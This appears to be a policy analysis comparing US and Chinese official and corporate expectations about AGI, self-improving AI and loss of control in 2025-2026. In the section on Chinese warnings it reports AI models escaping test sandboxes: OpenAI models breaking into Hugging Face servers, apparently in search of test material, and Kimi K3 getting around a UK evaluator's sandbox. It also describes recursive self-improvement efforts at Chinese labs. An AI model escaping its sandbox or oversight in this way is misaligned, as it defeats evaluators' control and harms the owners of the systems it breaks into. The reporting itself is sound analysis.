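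The opposing explanation is that rules would hurt smaller rivals more than the leaders. Basu (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster"*, reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suspected a coordinated campaign connected with the coming election and the threat from open-source AI. That motive could explain a demand for licenses, but it fits less well with a call for the leading companies to slow their own work.

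### Trump's remarks from September to November

Trump answered Amodei within two days, and over the next ten weeks he spoke about AI's dangers in several tones. Reuters reported his remark about guardrails, and Bloomberg reported the one about robust regulation. The other remarks come from ABC News, Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026), and the task force announcement.

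| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Main message | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Social media posts | AI "destroying Humanity" is "a HOAX" | AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART" president as its guardrail |
| September 22 | Speech to the UN General Assembly | "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" | "we have to be careful" |
| October 4 | Announcement of a task force | A "Super Intelligence Force" will deal with AI | None reported |
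| Early November | Remarks on AI risk | "I don't mind guardrails" | They must not leave the United States far behind China |
| November 19 | Talks with foreign leaders in Shenzhen | "we oppose any form of robust regulation" | AI's "bad elements" need careful management |

In the first and most extreme remark, Trump said that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. The same day he called Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu noted that Trump had put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments.

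Trump still expected AI to be powerful. At the UN he predicted that it would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and his complaint about China makes sense only if falling behind would be harmful. He denied the third part of an expectation, the danger, but asserted something close to the second. He did not say when AGI might come.

Trump's AI task force was the first sign of a change. Its heads are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump announced it a week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), so they may have influenced him, although he had floated an "AI Force" on September 19, before that meeting. Choosing an intelligence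 chief makes sense if the government is worried about dangerous models or Chinese ones. But the force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), which would make at least as much sense if the government were worried about voters as if it were worried about superintelligence.

By November Trump had moved from denying that there was anything to guard against to conditionally accepting guardrails. His position changed less than the words "hoax" and "guardrails" suggest, since he had already urged care in September and in Shenzhen he still rejected strong regulation.

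### A belief, a slogan or a bargaining position

The new name is probably the least informative part of this record, though it is the most striking. Walker found it unclear whether Trump was using "superintelligence" in its established sense, and the White House did not answer the question.

The way Trump chose the name suggests that it is a slogan. He had asked his followers on Truth Social to vote on alternatives, and in at least one poll they preferred "superior intelligence". People were protesting against data centers at the time, and his advisers warned that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) mentions the change alongside his earlier renaming of the Gulf of Mexico as the "Gulf of America" and of Lake Ontario as "Lake America". In his UN speech he also described superintelligence as a "major new technology" that brings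 challenges like any other. He would be unlikely to describe it that way if he had come to expect machines far beyond human ability.

Another part of the speech is easier to explain as a bargaining position. Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, two days before he received Xi in Washington and as more than 20 mostly European countries were asking for binding safety measures. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios repeated the point after the visit, writing that dialogue with China could not be allowed "to drift toward global governance". A negotiator who might later accept limits has reason to begin by refusing them. But the administration had opposed foreign regulation of AI since Vance's speech in Paris, when it was not expecting such a negotiation, so Trump may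 simply have meant what he said.

### What the government did

The government's actions have been more consistent than Trump's remarks, though still mixed. Public spending shows little sign that the government is preparing for AGI. The Action Plan recommends investment in new approaches to AI without naming a sum. Vance expected total spending on AI to reach about $700 billion in 2028, with more than half of it in the United States, and he credited this to innovators working under light regulation. Private companies were making the large bet on AGI, while the government helped them get land and permits.

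Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within a day of taking office and did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later. Officials who thought loss of control unlikely would be expected to leave AI largely unregulated for that long. However, the government did temporarily ban one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump said that his administration had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Because a ban deprives the country of an American company's best technology, it could be credible evidence that officials feared what that technology could do. The evidence is less clear in this case because the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic and trying to have it declared a security risk.

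The administration loosened export policy by repealing Biden's diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation on the worldwide sale of AI chips, within four months of taking office and later approving the H200 sales. It continued AI testing under a new name and with a narrower list of dangers.

Different parts of the government acted on different expectations. Congress told generals and admirals to prepare for AGI in the same month that the president agreed to sell China better chips. CAISI and DARPA had instructions to study how frontier models could fail or do harm, while Sacks was calling fear of them an industry. In the same month that Trump called rogue AI a hoax, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's side proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The proposal suggests that Bessent's side took the risk of such incidents seriously,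 but not necessarily that it expected AGI, since ordinary hacking by agents would justify an alert system.

### Skeptics in both capitals

By the summer of 2025, the officials who ran AI policy in both capitals sounded more interested in AI as a useful technology than in AGI, as Beijing does in the usual account of 2023. Neither the Politburo readout of April nor the Action Plan of July mentions AGI. Sacks hoped to win by getting the whole world to adopt American technology, and Beijing, according to Kristy Loke, also hoped to win through adoption.

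Some of the convergence that observers date to 2025 therefore came from an American election. Biden's aides had treated AI as a contest that chips could decide, and the election replaced them with people who doubted that view. The gap could narrow without either government learning anything new about AGI. Beijing may not have noticed the change. Paul Triolo described that spring the impression of an American race to AGI, which Chinese analysts could easily have formed from American companies and congressional commissions.

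Despite this resemblance, the two governments described AI's dangers differently. Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks ten weeks after Vance complained of hand-wringing. They still differed in Shenzhen in November 2026, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The Americans whose views on risk were closest to Xi's were Amodei and Altman, who do not speak for their government. A comparison between the two countries can therefore show convergence or divergence, depending on which Americans it includes.

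## Chinese companies' plans for AGI, and the money and chips behind them

Since late 2025, several Chinese executives have talked about AGI, and even superintelligence, in terms similar to those used at US AI companies. Neither they nor American executives such as Amodei and Altman speak for their governments.

### Eddie Wu's three stages

The best-known example is a speech by Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, in Hangzhou on September 24, 2025. Alibaba runs online shops and a large cloud-computing business, and develops the Qwen models. Wu defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, an English transcript, quotes him as saying that achieving it "now appears inevitable". Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* translates this as "now appears to be a certainty". Wu called AGI a beginning, to be followed by a superintelligence that improves itself.

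He expected the path to superintelligence to have three stages:

1. **Emergence of intelligence.** Models learn from the text that people have put on the internet, until they can hold a conversation and reason through several steps.
2. **Autonomous action.** A person sets a goal, and AI breaks it into tasks and carries them out with software and machines, writing new code as needed. Wu said that AI had already reached this stage.
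3. **Self-iteration.** AI surpasses people by learning from raw data about the physical world and by improving its own training systems and design.

Wu illustrated the third stage with a carmaker. Its managers plan next year's model from surveys and meetings, which give them only second-hand information. An AI with all the data from the cars themselves might design a much better model. Wu expected an early form of superintelligence to emerge after enough cycles of action and feedback, and technological progress to accelerate beyond what people can imagine.

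Wu gave no date for AGI. His one long-range forecast was that Alibaba's data centers would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He thought only five or six giant cloud platforms might remain in the world. That outcome would be decisive for companies, but little can be inferred from it about countries. He said he was optimistic about the dangers, and he did not discuss loss of control.

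NBC News covered the speech on October 4. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes the NBC article as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications. Wu repeated the three stages at a conference in Wuzhen that November. In the account by zhangxinyue (2025) for the news site TMTPost, the second stage is called AGI, although Wu had said in September that AI was already in that stage. He may therefore use the term more loosely than his definition implies.

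Wu also had a commercial interest in predicting a world full of AI agents, since they would need the cloud computing that Alibaba rents out. In the same speech, he promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba had already committed to AI infrastructure over three years. ChinaTalk's introduction to Afra's article says Wu seemed sincere, but suggests that the jump in Alibaba's share price best explains the new tone.

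Afra took the speech more seriously, partly because Wu rarely speaks in public. Large Chinese technology companies had avoided grand visions since 2020, when Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticized China's financial regulators and the authorities then stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group. As Alibaba's chief executive, Wu would have been careful not to provoke Beijing again. The speech is therefore also weak evidence about officials, because Wu evidently judged that they would tolerate talk of superintelligence, though he may not have thought they believed in it.

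### AI that improves itself

Wu described self-improvement as something in the future, but a year later several Chinese companies said they had begun working on it. Zhipu (Z.ai in English) had the most explicit plan. On August 31, 2026, its founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, told investors that its next major model, GLM-6.0, would be "fully self-training". Two weeks later Zhipu explained the term in a stock exchange filing, which 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* summarizes. Each new model will train in environments that the previous model built, and Zhipu calls this loop recursive self-improvement.

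The loop has three parts. First, models generate training data by playing against one another. Automatic checks, other models and human spot checks then remove the bad examples. Second, agents collect real tasks, attempt them, and write programs that can check solutions, so the tasks become exercises for the next model. Third, the model helps rewrite the software Zhipu uses to train and run it.

Only the last part has produced a prominent public result. On September 17 Tang reported that an agent based on GLM-5.3 had built the system for serving a smaller model to customers on 100,000 Chinese chips. The work took two weeks and raised the chips' throughput to 3.2 times its starting level. The agent made the model more efficient to run rather than more intelligent, but such gains can also speed up training, because reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1 requires a model to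 produce huge numbers of attempts.

A survey by a Chinese technology site, 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, describes related work at other companies:

- DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built a system that creates about 3 million sandboxes a day. These are isolated environments in which agents can practice, and the agents help build the next ones.
- ModelBest had AI write software for training large models. The software overtook Nvidia's established equivalent in two and a half days, whereas three to five top engineers would have needed at least six months to write it.
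- Moonshot put an agent in charge of watching its training runs. When a run becomes unstable, the agent chooses among 26 recovery plans and restores an earlier version.

Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. In ChinaTalk's account of Chinese self-improvement, Zilan Qian notes that MiniMax did not mention recursive self-improvement, and warns that analysts who search for the phrase will miss laboratories that do the work without using it.

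By the autumn, companies had a financial reason to apply the label "self-training" to ordinary automation, which made it easy to overestimate what they were doing. 雷峰网 reports that a start-up could raise its valuation by at least a fifth by putting the term in its pitch, and Zhipu's shares rose 8.29% on the day of Tang's announcement.

A better test is how much of the loop still depends on people. In September, 35 researchers from Chinese universities and companies including ByteDance published a five-level scale for this in *The Last AI Built by Humans* (also covered in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). They placed most of the world's leading systems between the first and second levels. 雷峰网 reports that no Chinese company yet dares to let AI rewrite a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Tang said the hardest problem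 was getting a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how well its training had gone.

American companies had gone further, or at least had published better evidence. OpenAI's October figures on how much research its agents complete unaided have no public Chinese equivalent. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close a gap with Anthropic.

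Qian found a deeper difference over what AGI requires. Many American laboratories expect AI to automate programming and then research, which could go very fast because the work happens inside computers. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to need experience of the physical world. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described building a "brain" that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet and retraining it on the results of its actions. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University describes a similar sequence that starts with conversation with people, moves to practice in virtual worlds and ends with robots.

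If this theory is right, AGI would probably arrive later, since robots take time to build and cannot repeat an experiment millions of times an hour. A sudden, decisive lead would also be less likely, and a country with many factories would have an advantage over one with many advanced chips. Qian suspects that the shortage of chips helped make the theory attractive in China. But the announcements from Zhipu, ModelBest and DeepSeek that autumn, after Qian wrote, were almost entirely about software. Chinese and American companies appear to be converging, at least on method.

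Expectations about AGI's dangers may also be converging, though there is less evidence for this. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and thinks it creates new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu is an obvious exception.

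### The wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. Such plans are among the party's most authoritative texts. The plan's main statement on AGI is half a sentence in a section on models and algorithms. In Euclera's translation, the state will support work on agents, swarm intelligence, embodied AI and models that handle images and sound as well as text, and will be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese phrase, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, has no word for "actively". The plan then promotes the coordinated development of general-purpose large models and models for particular industries.

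The draft plan immediately revived the old dispute over how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Xinhua's official English summary, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), translated it as "artificial general intelligence". In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Johanna Costigan preferred "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo wrote of artificial general intelligence.

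The best argument for reading the term as "AGI" comes from Qian, who points out that the drafters listed it separately from general-purpose models. China already had many such models by 2026, so its planners had no need to explore paths to them. The drafters must have meant something that did not yet exist, though perhaps only a system more versatile than a language model, such as one that can both write a report and control a robot. The Politburo's 2023 sentence did not make this distinction.

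Costigan called this phrase the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI. Another candidate is a project to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", listed under brain science in a box of frontier research projects. Years earlier, CSET had listed AI modeled on the brain among China's state-backed routes to AGI. But the plan lists the project beside work on treatments for brain disease, so it looks like one research program among many.

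Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the new phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is true only if we don't count the 2017 plan, which uses the same term in a box of research topics. Trivium China reads "explore" as a hedge, a sign that Beijing is not convinced that making current models larger is the only route to AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) adds that the word implies no near-term date.

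The plan runs until 2030, and thousands of officials will use it to set budgets, but it gives them only half a sentence of instruction on AGI. Leaders who were confident of AGI by 2030 would probably have included more, unless they wanted to keep their expectations secret. The premier's work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. Costigan concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but not urgent. Unlike the 2025 Politburo readout or the AI Plus plan, this plan suggests that China's leaders consider AGI possible, but it is weak evidence that they expect it soon.

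### What the spending shows

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the combined spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Alibaba's original commitment comes to about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average for those four.

The start-ups are smaller still, but they raised large sums in 2026. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports the latest of three rounds that year by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) cites reports that DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. The figure for Zhipu's research spending comes from *National Business Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper.

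| Who | Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company spending** | | | |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | $650 billion on AI, announced | Brookings |
| Alibaba | Three-year plan, as of September 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion), with more promised | Geopolitechs |
| Zhipu | First half of 2026 | 2.13 billion yuan (about $320 million) on research | *National Business Daily* |
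| **Money raised** | | | |
| Zhipu | January to September 2026 | HK$75.5 billion (about $9.7 billion) | 量子位 |
| DeepSeek | October 2026 | At least $12 billion, reportedly under negotiation | Peng |
| **State-directed finance** | | | |
| Chinese banks | End of 2025 | 3.63 trillion yuan (about $520 billion) in loans to smaller technology companies of all kinds | DigiChina |
| **Computing power** | | | |
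| American companies | Early 2026 | Clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips | Brookings |
| Zhipu | September 2026 | 100,000 Chinese chips, for serving customers | 雷峰网 |

The table has two large gaps. No published figure shows what the Chinese state spends on AGI, and the bank loans cover every kind of technology. Companies also rarely disclose how much of their computing power they use for training. Zhipu can use 100,000 chips at once, but it was using them to serve customers, and a Chinese chip may do much less work than an American one.

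Someone might conclude from the first two rows that Alibaba expects much less from AI than Microsoft does. That would follow only if Alibaba could spend as much as it wanted. A company's actual spending is the smaller of two amounts:

actual spending = min(what it wants to spend, what it can obtain)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company convinced AGI is near wants to spend $60 billion a year, while one that expects only steady growth in cloud sales wants to spend $25 billion. If export controls and tight finances limit each to $18 billion, both spend that much, and an observer can't tell which one expects AGI soon. If the limit rises to $40 billion, the first spends $40 billion and the second $25 billion, and the observer can tell them apart.

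Chinese companies seem to be near such a limit. According to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 in December 2026 and said computing power had been the biggest constraint. Tang told investors that the best size for a model is debatable when computing power is limited. Zhipu's recent models all share one base of about 745 billion parameters, and the company improved them mainly through later training.

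Zhipu's accounts support founders' claim that a lack of chips is holding them back, although founders have reason to blame chips for a disappointing product. By the end of August, the company had spent only about 35% of the money from its July share sale, so money was evidently not its only constraint. It explained that computing power takes time to arrive after a contract is signed.

How companies and governments use their scarce chips and money is more informative than the totals. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu spent more than twice its revenue on research. In September it sold new shares at HK$714 each, less than half the price in July, while it still had HK$20.4 billion from the July sale. Selling so cheaply was a sacrifice for existing shareholders, which suggests that the company was in a hurry. It may have believed that AGI was close, or feared that investors would soon lose interest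 in AI shares.

Zhipu planned to spend about 60% of the new money, HK$23.5 billion, on its next model, the self-training system and computing power. The computing power includes chips for serving customers. A separate figure for training and research would be much better evidence, because a company that diverts chips from paying customers to train a model gives up income now for a capability it expects later.

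If Chinese leaders thought AGI was near and decisive, they might reserve the best chips for one or two laboratories and let them import as many more as possible. So far they have mostly done the opposite. Brookings notes that Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect Chinese chipmakers after Washington agreed to allow its sale. In its five-year plan, the government aims to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized companies. It commits only to feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, though these would be the most useful part of the plan for training a frontier model.

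The import restrictions are the best evidence here that Beijing does not expect AGI within a few years, because they weaken Chinese laboratories now in exchange for independence later. Leaders who expected AGI soon might also refuse American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at the worst moment, but they would probably have bought as many as they could first.

### One race or several

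Brookings argues that China is running several AI races and that AGI is not the main one. Chinese companies compete to make models efficient, to win users worldwide, and to put AI into cars, phones and robots. They often store a model's numbers in 8 or even 4 bits, which can halve the memory needed. They give many models away, and by early 2026 people had downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Robotaxis were spreading in Chinese cities, and several companies were preparing to make humanoid robots by the thousands.

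This explains China's spending well, because none of the three races requires $650 billion. It also fits the five-year plan, which gives "embodied" AI a prominent place. The weakness is that the races overlap with the pursuit of AGI. A laboratory with few chips would need efficient models whether it wanted AGI or cheap chatbots, and MiniMax's founder presented M4's efficiency as a response to the chip shortage. For scientists who think AGI requires a body, building robots is also part of pursuing AGI. Brookings named only Liang Wenfeng and Wu as exceptions to its generalization that Chinese developers say little about AGI, but Zhipu's announcements that autumn made it another exception.

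Another reading is that companies expect AGI while the state expects growth. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and cites Gong Ke, the head of a state-linked institute for AI strategy, who thinks bringing practical AI to everyone matters more than the grand story of AGI. But companies are not unanimous. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also contrasts China's practical aims with American interest in AGI. Still, this reading fits Tang's plans and the half sentence in the five-year plan, and it explains why officials spread computing power while Zhipu tries to concentrate it.

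The boldest interpretation is that officials have begun to adopt the companies' view. Qian argues that the plan's list of technologies closely follows what leading scientists had been saying. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University talked about swarms of agents in a 2025 speech on AGI. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in 2024 that combining generalist and specialist models would lead to AGI, and the plan promotes both kinds.

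The resemblance is weak evidence that Zhang influenced officials. The 2017 plan had already named swarm intelligence as a research priority, so officials did not need Zhang to suggest it. Developing general and industry-specific models together is also an obvious commercial policy. Similar lists do not show who influenced whom if scientists and officials both use terms that officials helped to create.

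### Links between companies and leaders

Company leaders have many opportunities to influence officials. Liang and the chief executive of MiniMax each attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang, and Liang was in the audience when Xi met entrepreneurs in February 2025. The new five-year plan calls for companies to have a larger role in national technology decisions. Ben Murphy of CSET noted in DigiChina that the plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches in state-funded projects, but he said it gives few specifics.

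Ideas about self-improving AI can also reach Xi through advisers. In January 2026 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, published a report saying that models had begun to improve by themselves through interaction with the real world and that data centers were entering "gigawatt-level" competition. The institute's head, Yu Xiaohui, lectured the Politburo on future industries that month, but the readout does not show whether Yu mentioned self-improving AI.

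Money also ties companies to the state, mostly by giving officials influence over them. Charles Sun of Yale wrote in DigiChina that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for Chinese products in government purchasing, and that subsidies had reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centers with Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the proposal was final because winning large public contracts required it in practice. Qian similarly found that state-backed laboratories presented AGI research as part of AI Plus, adopting the government's language to get support for their own aims.

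Local officials sometimes adopt the companies' language. *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, from the Beijing municipal government, calls Zhipu the world's first listed company centered on AGI foundation models. A city promoting a local success would probably repeat such a description without examining it.

None of this establishes that companies changed what China's leaders expect. Better evidence would be an idea that appeared first at a company, reached leaders through a known meeting or briefing, and then led them to do something they had avoided, such as reserving a large computing cluster for a single laboratory. The public record includes the meetings and some similar phrases used by companies and leaders, but no decision of that kind.

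## Chinese official warnings about loss of control in 2026

In 2026, as Chinese companies became more open about building AGI, officials and party publications also spoke more openly about losing control of AI. The main warnings came in an interview in January, a speech and a commentary in July, a minister's essay in September and a journal article in November. These sources vary widely in authority, and the most senior speaker did not give the most alarming warning.

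### A scientist and the party leader

On January 9, *People's Daily* published an interview with Zeng Yi about superintelligence, conducted by Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators. Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which helped set up the Wuhan AI platform, and heads an institute for AI safety in Beijing. China Daily printed excerpts in English a month later in *Superintelligence development* (2026).

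Zeng described AGI as a tool with many uses that approaches or matches human intelligence. He thought superintelligence would instead resemble a living being and surpass people in everything, with thoughts that people might not understand and so could not easily control. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Developers now align models largely by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Zeng expected this to fail on a superintelligence, and hoped that such a system might develop empathy and altruism of its own. He thought it "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to rush into something irreversible.

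Someone who accepts Zeng's distinction can welcome AGI and still fear what comes after it. That position is compatible with the five-year plan China adopted two months later, in which the government promised to explore paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

Zeng was the only one of the five to ask for slower development, but he was also the least authoritative. The newspaper's commentator only asked questions, and Zeng spoke for himself. China Daily added a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Zeng was already concerned about AI risk in 2023, when he signed an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The interview shows that editors at the party's main newspaper were willing to print a call for caution, but not that China's leaders agreed with it.

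Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 carries the most authority. According to Beijing Review's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), he asked about living with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he wanted authorities to watch both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, meaning roughly those from the technology itself and those from how people use it. He also said AI should "always remain under human control".

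At the Politburo session in April 2025, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks without naming any. In Shanghai he was more specific, saying what people might lose. But he could have been referring to weapons that pick their own targets, or to local officials who let software make their decisions. He and Biden used similar wording about nuclear weapons in 2024.

### The commentary on OpenAI's models

In mid-July, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently in search of material about the test. On July 24 the website of *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, published Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary on the incident, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?").

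Zhong Yan compares the models to a student who runs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers. To explain why a machine can be dangerous without malice, Zhong Yan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns more and more of the Earth's materials into them. Zhong Yan argues that an agent can take hundreds or thousands of small steps and arrive at a result its designers never imagined. Checking that everything a model tells its users is safe therefore doesn't guarantee that what it finally does is safe.

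Western AI safety researchers have made this argument for years. Zhong Yan also reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. It contrasts this with the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who expect machines to take over are projecting human behavior onto them. The commentary sides with Hinton, concluding that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction.

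Zhong Yan argues that Europe regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, which makes AI very likely to go off the rails. Zhong Yan cites the OpenAI incident as proof of this, but says the right response is to govern AI faster while developing it, and "absolutely not" (决不) to refuse it. Zhong Yan wants leading companies to proceed prudently and fit their models with guardrails, and wants clear limits on what agents may decide.

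The cheating student alone would have been enough to embarrass OpenAI, so the longer explanation suggests that somebody at the website considered the problem worth teaching to readers. The commentary's argument about American regulation became less convincing in August, when, AsiaOne reports, Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute was using to test it. Kimi K3 was made by Moonshot, a Chinese company that does not work under American rules.

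### Chen Yixin's six risks

On September 13 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed essay in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Official lists of AI's dangers were common that month. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) covered a briefing on September 1 at which Wang Lihong, an official at the regulator, had presented five. Chen had six, which a repost on the financial site 金融界 gives in his own words:

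| Chen's risk | His main examples |
|---|---|
| "Systemic" effects on political security | Hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors |
| A "disruptive" change in cyberattack and defense | American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which find software flaws quickly |
| Espionage and leaks on a larger scale | Foreign spies' web crawlers; Chinese users giving sensitive data to foreign AI products |
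| Monopoly that unbalances technological development | Export blacklists, technology controls, closed models |
| "Structural" strain on the governance of society | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| A "fundamental" change in warfare | AI used for intelligence and targeting in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Loss of control is not one of the six items on Chen's list. He comes closest in the third, where he mentions an open-source agent tool, nicknamed "lobster", that outsiders could use to take over a user's device. In that example, as almost everywhere else on the list, people do the harm and AI makes it easier.

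Chen's omission of loss of control is notable because he was writing less than two months after the *Qiushi* website had described it as real. The omission may reflect his job more than his beliefs, since a minister in charge of catching spies would naturally focus on espionage. But it is evidence against the whole Chinese leadership having become alarmed about rogue AI over the summer. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found that Chen saw the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states.

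The sixth risk concerns how decisive AI would be. Chen wrote that whoever can use algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. This strong claim about military advantage doesn't depend on AGI, because it concerns better targeting, which existing systems already provide.

Chen asked mostly for administrative measures. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, tighter security reviews, new laws covering AI from research to use, and more work on chips and basic software. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, an English translation by Cowhig (2026), describes innovation as "the primary driving force" of AI policy and security as "the baseline requirement". Under this formula, the government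 would keep developing AI while trying to maintain a minimum level of safety.

### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

Chen's essay came out the day after Amodei called for slower development. Chen did not mention the call, and Bloomberg saw no sign that the timing was coordinated. But *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that the government dismissed the American proposals even as it warned of threats to China's stability. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke, used the Chinese side's word for the American alarm, "fearmongering".

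The party press had reported that alarm to Chinese readers. In *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), the translator David Cowhig reproduces a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *Guangming Daily*'s website reposted the report on September 10.

In a later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Thorbecke attributed the rejection to a belief in Beijing that calls for a slowdown were an attempt to hold China back. Some in the Chinese industry had another explanation. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Huawei sells the chips they would need to do so. Xu's remark implies that concern about rogue AI would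 grow as Chinese models improved, and Kimi K3's behavior in August suggests that they were already advanced enough to raise the problem.

Beijing's refusal is weak evidence about how dangerous it thinks AI is. A pause benefits whoever is ahead, and Amodei had proposed coordination among companies, the United States and "other democracies", which leaves China out. Even a Chinese government that was terrified of losing control of AI would have had good reason to reject a plan that let its rival's companies set the pace.

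### What Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi*

The strongest warning is a single sentence in Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article about the difficulties of governing AI worldwide that appeared in the printed journal on November 16. The sentence ends a list of dangers that cross borders, after forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military command systems that leave less time for decisions. Qing Yuan calls this last danger "even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是) than the others.

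In the sentence, Qing Yuan states as fact that frontier models "already show signs of escaping human constraint" (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing Yuan then writes, with less confidence, that during an intelligence explosion AI "may" develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that there "may even" be major security risks that threaten human survival. Qing Yuan cites no incident for the first claim, though OpenAI's models in July are the obvious candidate. The preceding paragraph says that advanced agents have shown signs of continuous self-evolution, and that evaluators can hardly predict the limits of their abilities with traditional methods.

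The term translated as "intelligence explosion" is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). In English, an intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement, but *baofa* can also mean an outbreak, a burst or a boom. The more literal Chinese word for an explosion is *baozha*. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers took the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". An article in another party magazine supports their reading. In it, the computer scientist Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that June about the *baofa* of deep learning, meaning only that the field had taken off.

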